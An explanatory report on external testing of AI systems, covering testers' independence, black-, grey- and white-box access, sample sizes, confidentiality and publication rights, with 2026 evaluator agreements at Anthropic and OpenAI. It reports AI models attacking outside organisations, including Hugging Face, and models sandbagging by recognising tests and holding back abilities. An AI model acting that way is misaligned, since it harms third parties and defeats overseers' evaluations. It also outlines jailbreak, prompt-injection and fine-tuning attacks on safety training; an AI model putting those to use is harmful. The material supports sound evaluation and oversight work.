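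Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of external red teaming. It takes a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have, exposes testers to disturbing material, and spreads knowledge of attacks that still work. Outside tests can also go wrong, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged after the summer's incidents at two of its external partners. This is a reason to supervise outside tests closely, but little reason to prefer internal testers, since the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own environment.

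These objections don't show that insiders should stop testing or that outsiders could replace them. The developer's own team can test every week during development, while an outside team may have access for only two weeks. Outsiders also benefit most from insiders' knowledge when they can ask for it, so a developer that defends internal testing because its staff know the system well has a good reason to share its documents and let outside evaluators interview those staff.

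### What the rules require

ETSI's standard requires developers and system operators to test, but only recommends that they use independent testers. Under provision 5.2.5-2.1, both "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". ETSI uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, including the requirement to test. The bank could therefore have its own staff do all the testing and still conform to the standard.

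ETSI also doesn't define "independent". An external firm would presumably count, and a bank might argue that a separate in-house team does too. To convince others that it followed the recommendation, the bank should record in the test report who paid the testers, who chose them, what they could access and who approved the text. The recommendation about skills is easier to overlook, but a firm that has tested websites for 20 years may be independent and still know very little about language models. A firm can prove its skills through certificates and accreditation.

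The EU code goes further for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators examine each model's systemic risks. A signatory is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't secure suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. It must also give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and it may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

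The two exemptions closely resemble Microsoft's conditions about additional risk and the availability of assessors. The code omits Microsoft's condition about internal expertise, so a developer can't avoid outside evaluation by saying that its own team is good enough. Microsoft would have encouraged outside evaluation only when every condition held, whereas the code requires it unless an exemption applies.

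The exemption for developers that search for an evaluator without success could still become a loophole. A developer that starts looking two weeks before release and offers little access may well find that no suitable evaluator is available. Search efforts should count as reasonable only if they begin early and offer terms that a serious evaluator could accept. The comparison with an existing safe model has a similar weakness if the evidence about that model came only from its developer.

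For the models that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI named their outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind and xAI used outside evaluators without naming them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had worked with an academy under China's industry ministry. The Institute found no mention of external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Some of this comes from the companies' own survey answers.

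### Whether the September 2026 pledges have been kept

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised more than the code requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

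Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. This made the choice awkward, because a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. On the four-part scale, Faculty would score zero for both payment and selection.

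The negotiations with other evaluators were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams work. That might protect trade secrets, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly.

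By 15 October Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, has a more limited role and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage. These details come mainly from Anthropic, and METR did not immediately respond to Reuters.

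OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
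- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admits that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

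These are substantial projects, and the assessors may use model checkpoints, source code and training data where a project needs them. But the blogger points out that the assessors can't access Slack, where employees talk to each other, and that OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement on controls and outside auditors, and doesn't mention Altman's promise.

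On this evidence, OpenAI has begun to use embedded evaluators but has not given them the same access as employees. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It intends to invite Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

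## How much access testers need

How much access a tester needs depends on the claim the tester wants to support. Anyone with a customer account can show that the bank's assistant sometimes requests a fraudulent payment. A tester needs more access to show that the assistant almost never does this, or that the model has no dangerous ability its developer failed to notice. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see far more than a firm that types questions into the bank's assistant.

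### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. At the time, as far as the public knew, most voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied on queries alone.

With black-box access, a tester chooses inputs and studies the outputs. Good replies can't rule out a weakness, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. Testers also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If the bank's assistant refuses to quote another customer's letter, the tester doesn't know whether the model declined or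 a filter caught the answer, and a filter might miss the same answer in another language. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a fragment of text). These probabilities show how close the model came to complying when it refused. Suppose a model begins every payment request with the same token and, after reading a forged invoice, gives that token a probability of 0.2%. A grey-box tester could see this with one query, while a tester who saw only the replies would need about 1,500 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment request.

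White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights, gradients and activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and train the model further. Gradients show which small change to an input would most raise the probability of a forbidden reply. An attack program makes that change, recalculates and repeats. This works well for images, but text can't change by tiny amounts, so programs that attack language models use the gradients to guide a search among whole tokens, or alter the activations instead of the prompt. The prompts they find often look like gibberish, and a human tester would almost never come up with them. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so testers can use it to look for abilities that the safety training hid but did not remove.

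Casper and colleagues also think that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Testers could train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't predict this accurately, the model probably isn't using the user's politics. This is better evidence than even-handed answers, although the classifier might just be a poor one. The researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

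Outside-the-box access helps testers work out how a fault arose and whether the developer handled it responsibly. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to internal test results also helps outside testers avoid repeating tests the developer has already run.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the four types of access by the information a tester receives, listed in the middle column below. The second type includes the first, and the third includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate.

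| Access | What the tester receives | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the tester's own inputs | A failure exists, and inputs like these cause it about this often |
| Grey-box | Part of the system's workings, such as chains of thought, sampling probabilities or some activations | How close the model came to failing |
| White-box | All activations, the weights and the architecture | Whether much stronger attacks succeed, and where in the model the fault lies |
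| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, source code, documentation, logs, organisational records, versions trained to help without refusing, and the ability to fine-tune | Why the fault arose, and whether the developer knew about it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing. It argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Testers can query the system repeatedly and see how it behaves in practice, while putting fewer secrets at risk. The paper doesn't settle when testers need more access. Its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest, since they also consider queries useful.

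The bank can combine the types. It owns the orchestration software and the payment tool, so it can give its testers the source code, where a missing access check may be obvious. For the model, it can offer little more than black-box access and the supplier's documentation, which is not enough to rule out a backdoor.

### A taxonomy of access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access along three dimensions: the model itself, information about it, and time. Time is included because a tester with deep access to a model may still learn little in three days.

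Access to the model has four depths:

- None before release. Evaluators can test only the product on sale, with its filters and query limits, after any harm may have begun.
- Black-box. Besides ordinary queries, this can include checkpoints (versions saved during training), a "helpful-only" version that lacks training to refuse harmful requests, filters that testers can switch off, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.
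- Grey-box. Testers can fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects tokens, and see probabilities, some activations and the filters' verdicts. They may also see logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
- White-box. Testers have full access to activations, gradients and logits, can fine-tune the model towards an objective they define themselves, and can examine the filters separately from the model.

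The taxonomy divides information into four kinds, each with three levels of disclosure. "Dual-use" material has both peaceful and harmful uses.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, the model's intended behaviour, subjects of fine-tuning | Proportion of dual-use material, and how much got past the filters | Detailed composition, methods of selection, supervised searches of the data |
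| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and sampling | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Brief statements, such as whether any results conflict | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters | The filters themselves, safety training data, rules for staff access |

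Some testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun those that break. With more time, they can build tests for the specific model.

The dimensions of access affect one another. Testers with only a few days can't read a thousand pages of documentation, but the model's output probabilities may help them, because they then need fewer samples for the same precision. One kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. For example, even complete documentation is unlikely to reveal a backdoor to testers who can only query the model.

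From these dimensions the researchers build three access levels. They match each to a standard that the EU code uses to define "appropriate" measures.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, chains of thought, the helpful-only version and optional filters | Mostly minimal, with more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
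| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on testers' data, control of sampling, probabilities and filter verdicts | Adds tool and sampling settings, and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, logits, custom training objectives and the filters | Adds dataset contents, agent design, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Major jumps where the release decision depends on the result, or cases where secure tools make white-box access safe |

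The match is the researchers' own interpretation of the code. They say companies can clearly achieve AL2 and can mix levels across the dimensions.

Researchers use these labels less consistently than the tables suggest. Charnock and colleagues treat chains of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues call them grey-box. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, and Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey- or white-box access, depending on who defines the training objective. A test report should therefore list what the testers received, because "grey-box" alone is ambiguous.

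### What the EU code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to give model evaluation teams adequate access to the model when they assess systemic risk. This includes, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also provide the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, to the extent that the risk and the test method require them. Appendix 3.5 extends these requirements to independent external evaluators.

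The code requires developers to give testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a minimum, but the wording lets a developer argue for less time in a particular case. Developers must also provide computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

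"As appropriate" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The code lists gradients and activations alongside chains of thought, but Charnock and colleagues place gradients and activations in AL3, beyond the state of the art. They do so because white-box access has proved most useful on models anyone can download, and no outside evaluator had tried it on a proprietary model by January 2026. This describes practice fairly but is a poor basis for a standard, because companies could keep the standard low by granting little access. Without outside tests on proprietary models, the case for white-box testing of the most capable models also relies partly on extrapolating from downloadable ones.

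### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers can remove safeguards for a test by disabling the filters around the model or by supplying the helpful-only version. Either way, testers learn more about what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

Refusals distort measurements of what a model can do. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, testers learn little from its score about how many of the 60 it could have answered. An attacker might get past the refusals with a jailbreak, or steal the weights and remove the safety training. The EU code therefore tells developers to try to bring out a model's abilities as skilfully as the attackers they have in mind would, and to minimise the risk that the model hides those abilities.

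A success with the safeguards off shows that the version tested has the ability. To find out how often a customer could use that ability in the finished product, testers have to attack the product with its safeguards on.

The two results are hard to combine. Suppose a model without safeguards completes a harmful task in 40% of attempts, and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. If the two rates are independent, an attempt against the product succeeds about 0.4% of the time. But an attacker who finds a reliable jailbreak can reuse it, and their success rate then returns to nearly 40%. Publishing only the 0.4% would make the model look safer than it is, while publishing only the 40% would exaggerate the present danger from ordinary users.

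If a model can't complete a task with its safeguards off, the product with safeguards probably can't either. This can be reassuring, provided the testers used good tools and made a serious effort. The result is weaker evidence if the product has tools that the tested model lacked, or if the model recognised the test and held back.

Some tests work only if the tester is treated like any other user. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers studying a system want generous query limits, but special treatment would spoil a test of how well a company detects abuse across accounts. To find out whether the model company would notice a fraudster's prompts, a tester needs a normal account that the monitoring staff don't recognise.

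Testers can use a copy of the bank's assistant to measure how often a forged invoice makes the model request a payment, first with the bank's own filter off and then with it on. The difference shows how much protection the filter adds. Cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards also need the strict isolation that several testers lacked in the summer of 2026.

### How many attempts are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose testers try 300 times to make the assistant request a forbidden payment and never succeed. If the true rate were 1%, they would have about a 5% chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

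At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and would succeed about ten times on average. To keep this attacker's chance of any success below 5%, the true rate would have to be about 0.005% or less. To establish that with the same confidence, testers would need roughly 58,000 attempts without a success, nearly 60 times as many as the attacker makes. They can't type that many prompts by hand, so they would need automated tools and would need the developer to lift its query limits.

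The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and that each idea either works or fails regardless of wording. The testers then have ten independent results, and can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of such ideas work. Repeating the same prompt adds no information if the software always picks the most probable reply.

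Attackers also choose different prompts from testers. They learn from near misses and copy methods that worked elsewhere, so their success rate may be higher. Earlier attempts sometimes help the defender instead, because the bank can freeze an account after the fifth suspicious request and prevent the attacker from making a thousand.

The system may also change during the test. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators have had to work with very low query limits and with models that developers updated partway through. Some providers switched to weaker versions under heavy load without saying so. The results of a single test might therefore describe two or three different systems.

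A report on the bank's assistant should therefore state the number of attempts, the number of distinct ideas behind them, and the upper limit that follows. This is much more useful than saying "The testers found no way to trigger a payment." The limit still depends on assumptions, since Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without making some.

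### What testers have actually received

The Future of Life Institute compared the access that developers gave outside testers before releasing their 2025 models, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. The table combines its findings with the time that Charnock and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It shows the longest access and the deepest access that any tester had, though these may have gone to different testers.

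| Model | Longest access | Deepest access | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Queries through the interface | Snapshots from before release |
| GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base version without filters | Early checkpoints and final candidates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | A preview version; higher query limits than customers had |
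| Grok-4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version without filters | Final tests on the version later released; capped queries |
| GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base version without filters | No limit on queries |

Evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

All the model access in the table counts as black-box under the January taxonomy. The EU code's example of 20 business days is four weeks. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had less time than that, and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had less. Charnock and colleagues write that no leading developer seems to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI's answer about Grok-4 contradicts this, but the company named no evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check its answer.

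Testers usually received little information about the models. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely, if ever, had access to training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how companies trained and deployed a model. In one case, OpenAI told METR that its internal results were consistent with METR's findings. OpenAI therefore did not have to disclose those results, but METR could not check them. Government institutes sometimes learned more. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes several versions of their filters, details of how the filters worked, and lists of known weaknesses.

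In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that outsiders also get access too late. Apollo evaluates models for deception and hoped to work inside developers itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the paper's main example is persuasive. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face, and no test of a finished product could have prevented that. Twenty days of access during training gives evaluators very different opportunities from twenty days with a final version, but the January taxonomy records this difference only in its entry for checkpoints.

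The agreements of late 2026 are partly a response to this problem, and cover work in progress more than finished models. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, while METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But METR's access excludes the models' architecture, so it falls short of white-box access as Brundage and colleagues define it.

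ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors can also use the company's monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on the project. The terms for Apollo Research are the clearest example of deep but narrow access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the team can query intermediate checkpoints and study training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees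 who contact it without the company's advance approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Restrictions like these do less harm if readers know about them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

### Objections to deeper access

White-box tests can find problems that real attackers could exploit, even though those attackers usually have less access than the testers. A fraudster who attacks the bank can't compute gradients on its supplier's model, but may have years to work, while testers have a few weeks. Deeper access makes up for some of the missing time. Casper and colleagues also note that some of the most effective attacks on proprietary models came from white-box attacks on openly available ones. Prompts that worked on the open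 models also worked on models whose weights the attackers had never seen.

The objection is right about how testers should rank their findings. If exploiting a flaw requires access to the weights, the bank can usually treat it as less urgent than a flaw any customer could find. But the comparison with attackers does not apply when the concern is a model that deceives its developer or misbehaves without prompting, because no attacker is involved.

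A more serious worry is that weights or trade secrets could leak. Even grey-box access carries some risk, since a tester can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works for several developers might also pass on knowledge by accident.

Remote access can remove much of this danger. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Testers could do almost everything white-box access allows, but they could not copy the model. They might first develop their programs on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some requests would still be unsafe, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. The researchers therefore suggest letting developers object to a request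 and having someone else settle the dispute. They acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

Secure hardware might eventually let both sides keep their secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British institute tried such a system, but only with small models not in commercial use.

On-site work is more practical today. Evaluators use the company's machines in a controlled room, and the weights never leave the building. Similar arrangements exist elsewhere: the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and people buying companies routinely examine secret documents in "clean rooms". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols. Evaluators also accept duties of secrecy, as employees do. Casper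 and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, because rival developers try to recruit them. The environment should also protect testers by preventing the company from watching their tests and preparing the model for them.

The remaining objection is that developers are short of staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. A four-week test can delay the launch, and the model may change during the test. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, which reduce negotiation, and a single staff member to coordinate the work. Developers could also give testers access to earlier checkpoints and repeat only the most important tests on the final version.

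These measures reduce the cost, but some remains. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a leading developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one based mainly on direct evidence $1 million or more. Large developers can afford this for their most capable models. The EU code lets smaller companies ask the European AI Office for support or resources. For the bank, giving testers deeper access to its own software probably saves money, because testers who charge by the day don't spend the first week working out how the payment tool works.

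## What must stay confidential and what may be published

Testers with deep access acquire a lot of confidential material. After testing at the bank, a firm may hold the source code of the payment tool, some real customers' letters, and a forged invoice that reliably makes the assistant request a payment. The firm should delete the letters and keep the code confidential, but if it also kept the invoice secret, the model company would not learn of the weakness.

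### Five interests in secrecy

Readers of a report marked "confidential" need to know what the secrecy is for before they can tell whom they may show it to. In a test of an AI system, secrecy can serve five different interests.

| What needs protection | Whom to keep it from | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The client's trade secrets, including any model weights | Competitors, thieves and the public | As long as they are worth stealing |
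| Users' personal data | Everyone who doesn't need it for the test, including most of the testers | Until the testers delete it |
| Weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Possible attackers, and therefore the public | Until a fix or another protection is in place |
| Dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a weapon | Anyone without a checked and legitimate need | Indefinitely |
| The testers' own unpublished test questions | The model's developer | As long as the testers use them |

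Test questions need to be kept secret even from the developer, who is often the client, because the developer might train its next model on them. The model would then score well without being any safer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that publishing a test set carries the same risk, because it is hard to keep public text out of training data. Some publishers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps to reveal whether a model has trained on the file, but it doesn't prevent the training. The institute proposes holding back part of each test set, and thinks this part has to be large because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones. The secret questions also serve as a control. If a model answers 90% of the published questions correctly but only 70% of equally hard secret ones, it has probably trained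 on the published ones.

The institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer or owner of the system. With a working jailbreak, for example, the developer needs the exact prompts to fix the problem, and a government institute may need them to check the fix. The public should get a description too general for anyone to reproduce the jailbreak. For a set of questions about biological weapons, the institute suggests publishing how the evaluators built and validated it, possibly with invented examples, but not the questions.

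Sometimes two of these audiences want opposite things from the same document. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it can't publish for commercial reasons. But the make-up of the training data is also evidence about what a model can do, so a company can sincerely call something a trade secret and still be withholding the evidence that readers most need. A person who knows about past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

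### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which testers promise to keep specified information secret. The public rarely sees the terms on which developers grant access to non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues note. In November 2025, however, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors.

OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers everything testers learn about the company's business and technology, the work they produce, and the terms of the agreement. Testers may use this information only to do their work for OpenAI and may not disclose it. The usual exceptions are information that is already public, that the testers already had, or that they rightfully received from someone else. Under one of the excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which testers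 must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

Two years seems a reasonable limit because companies in this field replace their models within months. Keeping the agreement's own terms secret is harder to defend, because a tester who wasn't allowed to examine the filters, and isn't allowed to say so, will produce a report that looks more complete than it is.

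The bank can use a similar agreement with its testing firm, but it should add exceptions that let the firm tell the owner of a third-party component about a flaw in it, answer a regulator's questions, and state in any published report what the firm did not test.

### Vetting, workspaces and deletion

A confidentiality agreement lets the client sue after a leak but does little to prevent one. Vetting means checking the people who will do the work, for example their identity, employment history and conflicts of interest. Security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. The bank's testers probably won't need clearance, but people who test a model's knowledge of weapons for a government might.

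Vetting also gives the client some control over who criticises it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the teams now working inside the company. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair. A contract could reduce the problem by letting the company reject a person only on security grounds that it states in writing.

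Charnock and colleagues list further precautions that companies in other industries already use. Testers get temporary accounts that expire automatically and open only the files they need. Logs record who connected and what they did. Encrypted transfer protects documents that have to leave the building, and testers read the most sensitive ones in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see some material, on site and under a stricter agreement. Testers also remember what they learn, and Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. That would protect secrets, but because the field is so small, it would also leave some developers with fewer evaluators to choose from.

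The bank's firm should delete a real customer's letter once it has reported the exposure, but it needs the forged invoice and the records of each attempt until the bank has fixed the problem and the firm has retested it. The agreement can set a date for deleting these too, and should mention backups, which people tend to forget.

Testers increasingly use AI in their work, and older agreements may not cover this. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis "to AI agents". If one of the bank's testers pastes a transcript into a chatbot, the company behind the chatbot receives it and may store it. On a plain reading, sharing the transcript this way would breach a clause like OpenAI's unless the client had agreed to it. If the transcript contains a customer's letter, the bank is also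 responsible for another company handling personal data.

The simplest solution is a list of approved tools and accounts, configured so that the provider can't keep the data or train on it. For anything more sensitive, testers can run an openly available model on their own machines or use one inside the client's workspace. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could help protect secrets by reading documents that are too sensitive to share and giving auditors a summary. The idea is promising, but somebody would have to check the summaries. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the output of his team's analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

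### What the developer may keep

Testers who send questions to a model also give them to its developer, unless the developer deletes them. The EU code therefore forbids developers from storing or analysing evaluators' tests without permission. In return, outside evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

Developers often use zero data retention, a setting under which the service doesn't keep prompts and replies. The Institute reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators work with this setting, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai neither log nor retain evaluators' tests. OpenAI offers the setting on request, but said in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that this isn't always possible for new models before release. Testers most need it then, because the developer can still change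 the model. Most of these statements come from the companies themselves, and an outside tester can't easily check that a developer has deleted anything.

Deletion also removes evidence. Anthropic searched the stored records of its own evaluations and discovered that its models had attacked outside organisations. If an outside evaluator runs a test and the developer keeps nothing, only the evaluator has records to search. The evaluator should therefore keep full records for an agreed period, perhaps a year, and promise to search them if something goes wrong.

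### Who may review, delay or veto a report

Testers can protect all five interests and still publish something useful, but only if their contract allows it. The contract may let the company comment on a draft, delay it, remove passages or block it altogether. Comments are useful because testers make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors. Delaying a report makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw it describes, and removing a passage makes sense when it names a customer. Blocking the whole report is much harder to justify, since removing passages can protect any real secret.

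The contract excerpts OpenAI has published allow assessors to use their work for non-commercial research, but assessors must submit it to OpenAI for written approval before they publish. The clause sets no deadline for a reply, so OpenAI can block publication either by refusing or by never answering. Testers should therefore ask for a term that treats silence as approval after, say, 30 days.

In the excerpts, results from unreleased models are also confidential, and each version or snapshot counts separately. On a plain reading, results from an early checkpoint stay confidential even after the finished model is released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the released model. METR published a full report on GPT-5, so OpenAI doesn't always use its power to refuse publication. But OpenAI also decides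 what to include from an outside report in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model.

The agreements of late 2026 are more generous, though unevenly so.

| Agreement or standard | Who decides on publication | What the company may remove | What evaluators may tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | OpenAI, in writing | Confidential information, including results from unreleased versions | Nothing about the agreement's terms without consent |
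| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo Research, which will publish two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anything, since it has to approve the report | Depends on the same approval |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | METR | Narrowly defined material, such as customer data and details of the model's architecture | That it disagrees with a removal, without revealing the content |
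| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | The evaluator | Not specified | Methods, findings, access and the broader terms |

Reuters reports that Anthropic's second tier, between those of SecureBio and METR, gives evaluators much the same publication rights as METR's tier but less access. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and the first tier doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic told Reuters that new evaluators need its approval to publish while they learn how its models work. Inexperienced evaluators may well misread what they see, but giving Anthropic the right to publish a reply alongside their report would deal with that.

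METR promises to describe openly the scope, access and limits of its work at Anthropic. It has also proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. METR has already read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Such a review tells readers who can't see a removed passage whether someone who has seen it thinks the removal was justified.

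Under an unusual restriction in its terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an employee's account counts as evidence, which matters most when the employee is describing something nobody wrote down. Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction could cover the results outsiders would most want to see, since an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

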